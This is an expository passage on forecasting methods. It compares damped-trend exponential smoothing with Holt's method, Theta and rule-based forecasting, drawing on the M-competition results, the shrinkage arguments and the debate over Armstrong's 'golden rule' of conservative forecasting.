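Holt's method did worse than a forecast with no trend. The damped trend did better than both, with an error about 8 per cent lower than that of Holt's method. The average of the three forecasts did slightly better still, even though it included Holt's method, the least accurate in the table. In an average, an overshoot by one forecast can offset an undershoot by another.

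The choice of error measure doesn't explain damping's advantage in M4. MAPE favours damping a rising trend, but damping did well there under sMAPE, which penalises overshooting less than undershooting by the same amount, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) showed in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 120 has an sMAPE of 18.2 per cent and a forecast of 80 has one of 22.2 per cent.

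However, these are averages over very different data. Monthly series made up 48 per cent of M4, quarterly series 24 per cent and yearly series 23 per cent. Yearly series matter most for forecasting growth over several years, and their results could differ a good deal from the overall average. In the first competition, Holt's method clearly beat simple smoothing on yearly series, although the two tied overall.

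### Growth that is faster than a straight line

The M4 results also have limited bearing on exponential growth. Castle and colleagues pointed out that the benchmark methods did not transform the data, so "Holt" in these results is a straight line on the raw scale. Its poor score is evidence against extending that line without damping, but it doesn't show how well a straight line on a logarithmic scale would have done.

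There is some evidence that forecasters should work with percentage growth more often. Castle and colleagues found that the best transformation for the M4 series was mainly a choice between taking logarithms and leaving the data alone. They devised a rule for making that choice and adjusted it to improve forecast accuracy. Under the final rule, they used logarithms for about 97 per cent of the yearly series. They also noted that Legaki and Koutsouri had improved on Theta in the competition by transforming the data first.

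However, Castle and colleagues listed damping trends and growth rates among five general principles for economic forecasting, so they didn't recommend extending exponential growth undamped. Another principle was averaging forecasts from several acceptable methods. To see why Theta worked, they built a simpler version that adds half of the average past change in each future period and makes one correction for the latest forecast error. Applied to logarithms, this version halves the growth rate measured in logs.

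Even half of a growth rate can be very fast. For the earlier example of a series that has been quadrupling every year and has just risen from 0.25 to 1, the forecasts for six years ahead are:

| Treatment of the trend | Forecast after six years |
|---|---|
| Straight line on the raw scale | 5.5 |
| Half the trend on the log scale | 64 |
| Straight line on the log scale | 4,096 |

Half the trend on the log scale means doubling every year rather than quadrupling. The resulting forecast is far below the full exponential trend but almost twelve times as high as the straight line that the M4 benchmarks represent. So a forecaster could accept all the competition results about Holt's method and still forecast very rapid growth.

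The local and global trend model of Slawek Smyl and colleagues is the clearest case of a successful method that allows growth to speed up on the raw scale. Its forecast for the next period is

level + γ × levelᵖ + λ × recent trend,

where γ, the power p and λ are parameters estimated from the data. If p is 0, the middle term adds the same amount every period. If p is 1, it adds a constant percentage. Values in between give growth that is faster than a straight line and slower than an exponential. With γ = 1 and p = 0.5, for example, the middle term adds 10 when the level is 100 and 20 when the level is 400, so the amount doubles while the percentage falls from 10 to 5.

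Smyl and colleagues reported that their family of models beat the best of the original entries on the M3 data. This result counts against the idea that forecasts must always flatten towards a ceiling. It counts less against damping on a log scale, because for values of p between 0 and 1 the percentage growth from the middle term shrinks as the level rises. Like the other re-runs, this test used outcomes that were already public.

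Fast growth also makes MASE, the other main measure in M4, harder to interpret, because MASE divides each forecast error by the average past change. In the tripling series 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, the past changes average 20. The next value is 243, so a naive forecast misses by 162 and scores 8.1. It would score 1 on a series that rises by the same amount each time. Castle and colleagues showed that when growth is exponential, the naive forecast's expected score increases roughly in proportion to the length of the record. A long, fast-growing series can therefore count for much more than a slow one in an average MASE.

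### Later competitions and newer methods

M5 and M6 add little to the comparison between damped and straight trends. M5 participants forecast daily sales over the next 28 days, for which day-of-week patterns, promotions and days with no sales matter far more than long-run growth. M6 participants forecast how each asset's return over the next four weeks would rank among 100 assets. A trend shared by all the assets would leave the ranking unchanged, so even a perfect forecast of the general market trend would not have helped participants predict it.

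More complex methods became much more competitive during the period that includes M5 and M6. In his 2005 review, Gardner concluded that applying a damped trend to every series was still hard to beat, but by M4 the best entries could beat it. Smyl won M4 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, which learned from many series at once and had an average error nearly a tenth lower than that of the three-forecast benchmark. Damped trends and Theta remained good simple methods, but an expert with enough data and computing power could do better.

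Recently, developers have trained general forecasting models on very large collections of time series. These models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. The old M-competition data are a poor way to compare them with damped trends or Theta, because the outcomes have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. A convincing comparison would need outcomes from after the training period. For questions about long-run growth, it would also need many yearly series, because high scores on hourly electricity demand or daily sales wouldn't settle those questions.

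### Short horizons and varied series

In M3 and M4, as in the first competition, the yearly forecasts stopped at six years, so the competitions provide no data on whether damping helps even more after ten or twenty. Damping had its largest advantages in the 1985 re-run at 12 and 18 steps, but those were monthly forecasts, only a year and a year and a half ahead. Theta and a damped trend grow almost identically over six steps, so results at that range leave much undecided about longer forecasts.

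More series wouldn't necessarily show which method is better. Castle and colleagues compared one-step forecasts for the yearly series from M3 and M4, moving the cut-off forward one observation at a time over 12 dates. The rankings of the methods sometimes changed with the cut-off, and average accuracy varied about as much for the 23,000 M4 series as for the 645 from M3. They warned against declaring a method successful based on one sample. That warning applies to the official results of each competition, which use a single cut-off per series.

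Forecasters in the competitions also lacked most of the information they might otherwise have had about a series. The *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* noted that the first competition tested only extrapolation because there were no data on causal variables. In M3 and M4, the series had no names or dates, so participants couldn't have used knowledge of a planned factory or a coming change in the law. When a damped trend beats Holt's method under these conditions, it beats another forecast made from the same numbers alone, so the result may not apply to a forecaster who knows what is driving the growth.

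Even among forecasts made from past values alone, the method often mattered less than the series. Makridakis and colleagues analysed the variation in the first competition's errors and found that differences between series had a much stronger effect than the horizon, and that the horizon had a stronger effect than the choice of method. Their significance tests assumed normally distributed errors, which they acknowledged was false, so the exact test values deserve little weight. But the order is consistent with the rest of the results. In the 1985 re-run, damping cut the average error by about a tenth, while the best choice for a given series could be anything from no trend to the full trend.

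## Why damping improves average accuracy

Gardner and McKenzie designed the damped trend for practical reasons, and later work offers several explanations for its success: trends end, forecasters measure slopes imprecisely, the method adapts its form to each series, and past shocks distort the measured trend. These explanations imply different choices about how much to damp and which series to damp.

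### Trends that end without warning

*Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) sets out the model in which a trend survives each period with probability φ. McKenzie and Gardner call it a random-coefficient model because it multiplies the old slope randomly by either 1 or 0, whereas the standard damped-trend equations multiply it by φ every time. With probability φ, the series behaves like one for which Holt's method is best, and otherwise like one for which simple exponential smoothing is best.

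The probability that the trend survives k more periods is φᵏ. Summing these probabilities gives the expected number of further periods of growth, φ/(1 − φ), and the same sum sets the ceiling of the damped forecast. If we also count the period in which the trend ends, its expected life is 1/(1 − φ) periods, or five at φ = 0.8.

The earlier example, with a level of 100, a trend of 10 and φ = 0.8, shows how straight paths average out to a damped forecast. To keep it simple, suppose there are no other shocks and the series stays flat once its trend has ended. The possible values five periods ahead are:

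| Further periods of growth | Probability | Value in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 110 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 120 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 130 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 140 |
| 5 or more | 32.8% | 150 |

The average is 126.9, the same as the damped forecast, but each of these paths rises by 10 a period until it goes flat, rather than slowing down gradually. The most likely single outcome is 150, the value on the undamped line.

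An average is the best forecast for minimising squared errors, but the competitions mostly scored absolute errors. By that measure, damping improves accuracy only after a few periods in this example. Three periods ahead, the straight line is exactly right 51 per cent of the time, and its average miss is 10.5, compared with 10.9 for the damped forecast. Five periods ahead, the average miss is 23.1 for the straight line and 17.9 for the damped forecast. In the 1985 re-run, damping similarly helped most at long horizons, and it reduced mean errors more than median errors.

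The gap between the average and the typical outcome is much larger for exponential growth. Suppose a series quadruples every year, and this trend also has a 0.8 chance of continuing each year. Damping on the log scale gives a five-year forecast of 42 times the current level, which is the average of the possible outcomes only on that scale. Their ordinary average is 366 times the current level, because there is a one-in-three chance of reaching 1,024 times, and their median is 64 times. The damped forecast would badly mislead someone who needs the expected size of the series or has to prepare for its largest plausible value.

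Developing the model reversed McKenzie and Gardner's view of damping. They came to see trends that may break at any time as the more realistic description, and the straight line as a good approximation to it over short horizons. Previously, they had seen the straight line as a good description that must eventually fail, and damping as a correction for long horizons.

Accurate forecasts can't confirm this account, however, because the same damped forecasts are also optimal if the slope fades steadily, with the same φ. The two models differ in their prediction intervals, which should be much wider if trends end abruptly. *Card forecasts for M4* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2020) provides some indirect evidence on this. It reports that standard intervals for yearly series were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead. Breaks in trend would produce that pattern, but so would errors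 in the estimated slope.

The model also assumes that a trend that has lasted thirty years is as likely to end next year as one that has lasted three. This is doubtful if some series have more persistent trends than others. Suppose half the series in a collection have a φ of 0.95 and half have a φ of 0.6. Among trends that have already lasted ten periods, 99 per cent belong to the more persistent group, so their chance of surviving another period is about 95 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the collection as a whole. Fitting φ separately to each series can capture some of this difference, but a single φ for every series would damp the long-lived trends too much.

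### Slopes measured with error

Damping can also help when the true trend never changes. The forecaster must estimate the slope from a limited number of noisy observations, so the estimate has some error. Statisticians often reduce this kind of error by shrinkage, which means moving an uncertain estimate towards a fixed value such as zero.

Suppose the true slope is 10 a period and the estimate has a standard error of 5, meaning that it typically misses by about that much. If the forecaster keeps a share k of the estimated slope, the expected squared error one period ahead, leaving aside other sources of error, is

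(1 − k)² × 10² + k² × 5².

The left-hand term is the cost of shrinking a trend that really exists, and the right-hand term is the remaining noise. Keeping the whole slope gives 25. Keeping 80 per cent gives 4 + 16 = 20, which is the lowest possible value. In general,

best share = slope² / (slope² + standard error²).

| Standard error, for a true slope of 10 | Best share to keep | Typical error with the full slope | Typical error with the best share |
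|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10.0 | 7.1 |

If the estimated slope is uncertain, a small enough cut to it always lowers the expected squared error, because the cut reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias. But too large a cut can be worse than none. With a true slope of 10 and a standard error of 5, keeping less than 60 per cent of the estimated slope gives a larger expected error than keeping all of it. Halving the slope, as the Theta method does, helps only if the true slope is less than about 1.7 times the standard error.

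Many yearly competition series probably meet that condition. Castle and colleagues found that growth of 2.5 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, produces naive forecast errors typical of the yearly data when the record has 15 observations. The average of 15 yearly changes would have a standard error of 10/√15, or 2.6 points, about as large as the growth rate. The formula gives a best share of 48 per cent. Individual series differ a lot from this average case, but the result suggests that Theta's arbitrary half was close to the right amount of shrinkage for short, noisy economic records.

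Castle and colleagues also simulated yearly series, each with a constant underlying growth rate disturbed by ordinary noise and occasional large shocks. They compared a method that always halves the growth rate with Cardt, an average of that method and two others that adjust the damping to the data. At the lowest noise level, Cardt's average sMAPE was 14 per cent lower than that of the halving method (9.15 against 10.64). At the highest, it was less than 1 per cent lower (18.51 against 18.66). This fits the shrinkage account, since always halving the growth rate should reduce accuracy most when the data allow a good estimate of that rate. The simulation included no undamped forecast, so it doesn't show how much damping itself improved accuracy.

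Rho, one of the methods in that average, damps the trend more when past changes are noisier. When it forecasts from growth rates, it calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval around average growth and uses the end nearer to zero. If the interval includes zero, it forecasts no growth. For example, if growth averaged 5 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 10 points over 25 yearly changes, the interval would run from 1.7 to 8.3 per cent and Rho would forecast 1.7 per cent. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, Rho would forecast 4.3 per cent.

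Shrinkage of this kind lowers the slope by the same proportion at every horizon, as Theta does. If the forecaster's only error is in measuring a constant slope, there is no reason to expect growth to fade.

### A method that changes form

Gardner and McKenzie proposed another explanation, that fitting the damped-trend method in effect chooses among at least 11 methods. When the search sets a parameter to exactly 0 or 1, the equations reduce to those of a simpler method. With φ = 1 and β = 0, for instance, the method adds a fixed amount every period. If α is also 1, it becomes a random walk with drift, whose forecast is a straight line from the last observation.

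The table shows how often the search selected each kind of form in their two fits to the M3 series, with starting values from the first five observations or from the whole fitting period, in per cent:

| Form selected | All series, first five | All series, whole period | Yearly series, first five | Yearly series, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard damped trend | 43.0 | 27.8 | 25.9 | 11.8 |
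| Other damped forms | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.1 | 45.3 |
| Undamped trend | 15.0 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| No trend | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The first two rows add up to the damped shares of 84 and 70 per cent, but the standard damped-trend model accounts for only 43 and 28 points of those totals. Simple exponential smoothing accounted for less than 1 per cent of the series, and Holt's method for 10 or 2 per cent, although Gardner and McKenzie had expected the damped-trend method to reduce often to one or the other.

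In the "other damped forms", β is zero, so new data never revise the slope. The method sets a slope at the start of the record and multiplies it by φ each period. With φ = 0.8, only 4 per cent of the initial slope remains after 14 periods, and the forecast is almost flat. So some of these series may have had an early trend that had already died out, a pattern Gardner and McKenzie describe as common in the M3 data. The percentages above don't separate these series from those with a current trend that will fade during the forecast. They also count a φ of 0.99 as damping, though it has little effect over a few periods.

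Yearly series needed damping least often. With starting values from the first five observations, about 29 per cent of yearly series needed no damping, compared with 5 per cent of monthly series. With starting values from the whole period, the figures were 43 and 21 per cent. The most common form for yearly series was then the random walk with drift, at 24.3 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent when starting values came from the first five observations. A regression over the whole period already summarises the average trend, so there is less reason to revise or shrink it afterwards.

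These results seem to conflict with those from 1985, when the fitted φ was below 1 for only about 20 per cent of the yearly series, compared with 71 or 57 per cent here. The 57 per cent figure is the closer comparison, because the 1985 tests also took their starting values from a regression, but the gap is still large. The 1985 test had 20 yearly series. If the true share were 57 per cent, a random sample of that size would contain four or fewer damped series less than once in a thousand times, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap. One likely reason is that most of the 1985 yearly series had strong trends. The search procedure may be another, because in 1985 Gardner and McKenzie used a grid whose smallest step was 0.005, whereas their later study used Excel's Solver, which could settle on values of φ just below 1. Neither 20 nor 57 per cent is a reliable estimate of how often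 yearly trends fade in general.

The method probably succeeds partly because it is flexible enough to keep a steady trend and drop an erratic one, which neither Holt's method nor simple smoothing can do alone. But the evidence doesn't suggest that accuracy depends on finding the correct form. *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2009) reports that the change in starting values altered the selected form in many series, yet average error only rose from 16.7 to 17.2 per cent on yearly series and fell from 9.6 to 9.2 per cent on quarterly series. McKenzie and Gardner also cite a test on the M3 data in which the damped trend alone compared favourably with choosing a method for each series by information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Choosing a method for each series should have had an advantage if accuracy came mainly from picking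 the right model.

### Breaks in the record

Castle and colleagues recommend damping growth rates because economic series undergo structural breaks, which are lasting shifts in a series' level or growth. They list financial crises, trade wars, conflicts and policy changes among the causes. Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that these breaks are the main reason economic forecasts fail, and that using a somewhat wrong model is fairly harmless when no break occurs.

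A single past break can distort the estimated trend. Suppose a series grows by 2 per cent a year for twenty years, except that one year includes an extra jump of 30 points. Average growth is then 3.5 per cent, and extending it for six years adds 21 points of growth where the underlying trend would add 12. Halving the average growth rate adds 10.5 points, which is much closer to 12. But if the jump had been a 30-point drop, average growth would be 0.5 per cent, and halving it would make the forecast worse. Removing the largest change before averaging gives 2 per cent in both cases.

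Delta, the third method in the Cardt average, combines this kind of trimming with damping. It averages past growth rates, leaving out the largest when forecasting one step ahead and the three largest for later steps. If growth over the last six observations was lower than this average, it uses the lower figure, and if the two have opposite signs, it forecasts no growth. Doornik and colleagues reported that Delta beat Theta on the yearly M4 series by a wide margin, which they attributed partly to damping that adapts to the data and partly to the use of logarithms. The rule deliberately follows slowdowns but not accelerations. That suits data in which unusually fast growth tends to be temporary, but it would persistently underestimate a series whose growth had permanently sped up.

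Competition results give this argument for damping limited support. Doornik, Castle and Hendry entered M4 with Card, which combined Delta and Rho and added a step for seasonal patterns. According to Climate Econometrics' *Card forecasts for M4* (2019), Card ranked ninth for accuracy among the 50 or so teams that completed all the forecasts. It was the most accurate on hourly data, where daily and weekly patterns matter far more than long-run trends. Its yearly forecasts, where damping should matter most, were less accurate than its designers had expected.

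The argument from future breaks holds only if slopes tend to move back towards zero after a break, as McKenzie and Gardner assume. If a change in growth is as likely to be upwards as downwards, the current slope is still the best guess on average. Breaks then make the forecast more uncertain, but damping towards zero doesn't improve the average forecast. Holt's method is optimal for a model of this kind, in which the slope changes at random, with no tendency to return to any particular value.

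### Typical slopes and steep trends

It is sometimes better to shrink a trend towards the typical growth of similar series than towards zero. In the random-coefficient model with a trend of 10 and φ = 0.8, expected growth in the fifth period is 3.3 if the slopes that follow a break average zero. If those slopes average 6, because series of this kind usually grow, expected growth is 7.3. The same applies to noisy measurement. If similar series typically grow by 3 per cent a year and the data justify keeping half of an estimate's difference from that rate, an estimate of 9 per cent should come down to 6 and an estimate of 1 per cent should go up to 2.

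People seem to make a similar adjustment when they forecast by judgement. Harvey and Reimers (2012), in *Trend damping*, found that people damped steep trends but exaggerated shallow ones. They concluded that people had adapted to the rates of growth and decay typical of their environment. This is evidence about human habits rather than accuracy, but the habit is sensible if the series being forecast resembles the ones people are used to.

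Measurement error is the only reason to damp that applies to any noisy slope, but it is a weak reason when the trend is steep relative to the noise. Suppose the yearly growth factor of the series that quadruples every year typically varies between about 2.4 and 6.6, a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. After ten yearly changes, it is best to keep almost 99 per cent of the log-scale slope. This lowers the five-year forecast from 1,024 times the current level to about 937 times, whereas damping with φ = 0.8 would lower it to 42 times. Noise alone would justify a cut that large only if the standard error were more than nine-tenths of the slope.

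The other reasons depend on the kind of series. Flexible fitting helps if the record is long enough to distinguish a steady trend from a fading one, and protection against past breaks helps if the record contains jumps that inflated the slope. For a steep and steady trend, the main argument for heavy damping is that such trends end. A φ of 0.8 a year implies a one-in-five chance each year that the trend will end, and a short, smooth record of growth provides almost no evidence about whether that figure is right. A forecaster would have to estimate it from the histories of comparable series or from knowledge of what sustains the growth.

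## When knowledge of causes should change the damping

Competition entrants mostly knew little about what sustained the trends in their series. The forecasting researchers J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy used the yearly series from the first M-competition to test how much such knowledge would have helped. They wanted to avoid a full causal model, which would require the forecaster to identify the important causes, collect data on them and forecast each one.

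### Causal forces

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, defined causal forces as the combined direction in which all the factors acting on a series push its trend. The forecaster chooses one of six labels:

| Label | Push if the trend has been up | Push if the trend has been down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Units sold in an expanding market |
| Decay | Down | Down | Cost of making a technical product |
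| Supporting | Up | Down | Property prices, possibly |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Stocks held relative to sales |
| Regressing | Towards a known average | Towards a known average | Share of births that are male |
| Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Exchange rates |

Holt's method extends any trend, upwards or downwards, so it implicitly assumes supporting forces. Armstrong and Collopy found no supporting forces among the 79 series whose forces they could identify clearly. The assumption matters only when the forces conflict with the trend. If a series is rising, for example, growth forces favour extending the trend just as supporting forces would.

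The label can change while the past data stay the same. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) labelled mail sent by members of the US Congress as growth. If members had been required to pay for their own mailings from 1976, the label would have been decay and the forecast much lower.

### From a label to a forecast

The labels feed into a larger system that Collopy and Armstrong (1992) described in *Rule-Based Forecasting*. They built it from interviews with five forecasting experts and recordings of the experts at work. Its 99 if-then rules combine four forecasts: the naive forecast, a regression line, Holt's method and a similar smoothing method by Brown. The label affects both the weight on the naive forecast and the damping.

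Suppose a series stands at 100 and all three methods with a trend estimate a rise of 10 a year. The table applies the rules for the long-range forecast, leaving out further adjustments for noise, unusual observations and the starting level:

| Label | Weight on the naive forecast | Trend used | Damping per year | Forecast after six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0% | 10.0 | none | 160 |
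| Unknown | 5% | 9.5 | 5% | 150 |
| Decay | 15% | 8.5 | 10% | 140 |

Damping of 5 per cent a year means φ = 0.95, applied here from the second year. If the series had been falling by 10 a year instead, the growth label would have weakened the trend and the decay label would have left it unchanged. The rules limit the labels' influence, since even the decay label leaves two-thirds of the projected rise in place.

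Collopy and Armstrong also used knowledge of the subject to choose the scale. They judged that 83 per cent of their series grew by percentages rather than fixed amounts, and took logarithms of those series. Their judgement produced more accurate forecasts than choosing the scale that best fitted the past data.

Some knowledge should change the level but not the trend. General Motors lost 20 per cent of its annual sales to a strike in 1970, the last year before the forecast period. Collopy and Armstrong adjusted that observation, because a temporary loss would otherwise have lowered the whole forecast.

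### Tests of rule-based forecasting

Collopy and Armstrong tuned the rules on 36 yearly series, then tested them on 90 others in three batches, revising the rules between batches. Compared with a simple average of the competition's methods, the rules reduced the median percentage error by 13 per cent one year ahead and 42 per cent six years ahead.

Most of that improvement came from the rules themselves rather than the causal labels. On the 104 series that Armstrong and Collopy could label, the median error six years ahead was 19.6 per cent for the simple average, 14.3 per cent for the rules with every label set to "unknown", and 12.5 per cent with the labels restored. The labels contributed about a quarter of the gain, and they helped only when the forces were clear. On the 25 series with unclear forces, they raised the error from 13.0 to 13.9 per cent, although this difference was not statistically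 significant.

Among the 79 series with clear forces, 92 per cent had the growth label and 96 per cent had been rising. For most of them, the label led to less damping than "unknown" would have. The labels also affected the estimated levels, so the result can't be attributed to damping alone, but it suggests that a rising yearly trend with a recognisable cause needs less damping than one without.

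Armstrong and Collopy called the conflicting cases contrary series and drew a simpler rule from them, which was to ignore the trend if the forces oppose it. They compared Holt's method with the naive forecast on contrary series from five collections. The errors below are medians for forecasts six years ahead, or 18 quarters ahead for the Navy data.

| Collection | Forecasts | Holt's method | Naive forecast |
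|---|---|---|---|
| First M-competition | 20 | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Other economic and demographic series | 61 | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Product sales | 32 | 28.1% | 18.0% |
| US Navy personnel | 535 | 20.1% | 12.8% |
| Epidemics in China | 95 | 133.0% | 71.8% |

These differences are large, but much of the table doesn't test outside knowledge. Armstrong and Collopy treated every Navy forecast as contrary because they had no information about other forces. They labelled an epidemic as contrary whenever its growth slowed, which a program could have detected from the numbers. Without those two collections, only 113 of the 743 forecasts remain. On the 20 M-competition series, the result also depends on the error measure. Holt's method did slightly better than the naive forecast six years ahead when Armstrong and Collopy divided its error by the naive forecast's error for each series and took the geometric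 mean of the ratios, which was 0.90.

They also labelled the competition series years after the outcomes had occurred. They had only general knowledge of the subjects, but it could have included some hindsight. Contrary trends made up only about a fifth of the economic data, so Armstrong and Collopy estimated that their rule would reduce the error across all such series by less than 4 per cent one year ahead and almost 9 per cent six years ahead.

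### Gardner's reply

The system's four forecasts did not include a damped trend, and Holt's method is a weak benchmark. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, therefore ran the damped trend alone on the same data. He chose its parameters to minimise absolute errors instead of the usual squared errors, which reduced the median error over all six horizons from 8.4 to 7.8 per cent before any editing of the data. The next table compares the methods on the 90 test series, using the average of the median errors in the three batches. The automated system is a later one by Vokurka and colleagues that identified each series' features without human help.

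| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Automated rule system | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Naive forecast | 5.8% | 26.0% |

Gardner concluded that neither rule system was consistently more accurate than the damped trend, which is much simpler. This is right for forecasts one year ahead. Six years ahead, when causes should matter most, the original rule system's error was about a fifth lower than the damped trend's. But the rule system was more accurate only in the first two batches. In the third, the damped trend had the lower error (12.8 against 14.2 per cent). Gardner didn't have the errors for individual series, so he couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

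Knowledge of causes might have helped in one of his hardest cases. The series fell by 10 per cent in the six years before the forecast period, then grew by 250 per cent during it. The damped trend projected a further fall. A forecaster with good reason to choose the growth label would have weakened that downward trend, though no rule about damping could have predicted growth on that scale.

### The conservative rule

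Armstrong later made causal knowledge part of a general theory. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) advised forecasters to be conservative, which they defined as being consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. They had started from the narrower idea that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, but abandoned it because the available knowledge sometimes supports a large change.

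Their checklist of 28 guidelines includes four conditions for modifying a trend, usually by damping it:

| Condition | Papers measuring the effect | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
| The trend conflicts with causal forces | 1 | 31% |
| The forecast extends further than the past record | 1 | 43% |
| The short-term and long-term trends point in opposite directions | 0 | none given |

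The smallest of these figures has the best support. Damping improved accuracy in seven of the eight papers behind it, which include the reports on the first and third M-competitions and Gardner and McKenzie's re-run. The 31 per cent comes from Armstrong and Collopy's tests on contrary series, which compared the full trend with no trend and so didn't test partial damping. The 43 per cent comes from a study in which forecasters used 13 weeks of sales to predict new medicines' first-year sales. The average trend of similar products gave better forecasts than a standard marketing model. This supports borrowing a trend from comparable series, but it doesn't test damping towards zero.

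Armstrong and colleagues also claimed that ignoring a single guideline increases forecast error by more than two-fifths on average. This follows from an average error reduction of 31 per cent across all the guidelines with evidence, because an error of 100 is 45 per cent larger than an error of 69. Most of those guidelines don't concern trends. The equivalent increase from failing to damp an unstable trend is about 14 per cent.

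They allowed an undamped trend when damping would make the forecast depart substantially from a consistent long-term trend with well-supported and persistent causes. Their example was Moore's Law, stated as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. They argued that forecasting a slowdown would not be conservative without strong evidence that the causes had changed. They also advised against damping when an important change in the causes should strengthen the trend, such as the removal of a tariff or the launch of a much better product. A forecaster who wants to damp a long, steady trend with known causes therefore needs evidence to justify it. But their only procedure for identifying the causal forces is to ask three or more experts and accept the majority view, and an expert can easily name the direction of a force without knowing how long it will last.

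### The critics and the reply

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, accepted damping for unstable series but had reservations about the other three conditions. To act on a conflict between trend and causes, a forecaster must detect changes in the causes as they happen, or predict them, and decide how long a contrary trend has to last before it becomes the new normal. Gardner thought it was too cautious to damp whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. He regularly forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem, and mergers and policy changes often left him with a short relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. Moving a short-term trend back towards the long-term one can also be a mistake at a turning point. When a product's growth phase ends, the first sign is a short-term departure from the long-term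 trend, and a forecaster who discounts it will forecast too high.

He recommended fitting a damped trend first and using it as the benchmark for any adjustment based on causes. He acknowledged that it may forecast too little for strongly trending series, where knowledge of causes helps most.

In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) supported the main ideas but warned against applying the rule automatically, because no single extrapolation method can handle every forecasting problem. Their approach selected and weighted methods using basic features of each series, and according to Armstrong and colleagues it reduced errors by 5 per cent. Another commentary, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, objected that the word "conservative" could be misunderstood and called for more work on whether the principles apply to forecasts of probabilities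 and ranges.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe replied in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) that some critics had questioned how widely the rule applies without challenging its logic or evidence. Their reply doesn't answer Gardner's objections, which concern specific guidelines supported by at most one paper.

### When the causes conflict

A single label is inadequate if some causes push a series up and others push it down. Armstrong and colleagues recommend splitting such a series into parts and forecasting each separately. Road deaths, for example, equal the distance driven multiplied by deaths per kilometre. If driving grows by 5 per cent a year and the death rate falls by 3 per cent, deaths rise by about 1.9 per cent. If driving then stops growing while the death rate keeps falling at the same pace, deaths will fall by 3 per cent a year. A damped trend fitted to the rising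 total could level off but would not predict that fall.

Splitting is also risky, because errors in the parts multiply. If both parts are 20 per cent too high, the total is 44 per cent too high. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy reported that splitting British series on road deaths, injuries and accidents reduced the error by 16 per cent in 150 forecasts where preliminary tests had favoured splitting, but increased it by 42 per cent in 75 forecasts where they had not.

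### Trends extended by eye

Harvey and Reimers rejected two other explanations before concluding that people who forecast by eye damp steep trends because they have adapted to their environment. The first was that people start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend, but then they would also damp shallow trends, which they in fact exaggerate. The second was that people's forecasts drift towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment.

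Even a sensible adaptation can look like a bias in an experiment, because the correct answer there is usually the continuation of the formula that generated the data.

Adaptation is a less convincing explanation when growth is exponential. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponentially growing series and found that as many as two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of the value from the formula. The underestimation was worse for faster growth, and instructions about exponential growth didn't improve the answers. Some participants may have expected the growth to slow, but errors this large suggest that many people find compound growth hard to calculate in their heads. So the feeling that an exponential forecast is absurdly high is not, on its own, evidence for damping it.

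Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can err in the opposite direction. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 large rail projects in which the median forecast of first-year demand was 96 per cent too high. The laboratory results therefore don't justify correcting forecasts upwards as a general rule.

### What a forecaster must know about a driver

A driver is a cause of a series' growth, such as spending or a technical improvement. To adjust a fitted trend because of a driver, the forecaster needs to know roughly how much of the past growth the driver produced, and how and when the driver will change. The evidence for that change must come from outside the series, because the fitted trend already reflects the past values.

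Suppose the series in the earlier examples quadruples every year because spending and efficiency (output per unit of spending) both double. If a fixed budget stops spending from growing after two years while efficiency keeps doubling, the series will reach 4² × 2³ = 128 times its current level after five years, rather than 1,024 times. A damped trend with φ of about 0.88 gives the same figure in year five, but it is too low in year two (10 times instead of 16). When the date of the change in growth is known, it is better to put the change directly into the forecast.

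If the forecaster knows only that spending growth has a one-in-five chance of ending each year, damping is appropriate only for the part of the trend that spending produces. Applying φ = 0.8 to the log-scale growth from spending and leaving efficiency undamped gives a five-year forecast of about 206 times the current level, compared with 42 times when φ is applied to the whole trend.

| What the forecaster knows | Treatment of the trend |
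|---|---|
| A driver will weaken or stop within the forecast horizon, and its share of the growth is roughly known | More damping, limited to that share, or a break at the known date |
| A driver opposes the trend, but its size and timing are uncertain | Somewhat more damping than the fitted φ |
| A cause of past slowdowns has gone, or a driver is about to strengthen | Less damping than the fitted φ, or a steeper trend |
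| The main drivers have commitments or physical room to continue throughout the horizon, and the past trend is steady | No damping beyond the small cut for measurement error |
| Only that the trend has lasted so far, or that it must end eventually | The fitted damped trend, with no adjustment |

The same driver can justify different damping at different horizons. A signed two-year budget may justify leaving the trend undamped for two years, but it provides little information about the eight years after that.

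## How straight-line forecasts of technology have fared

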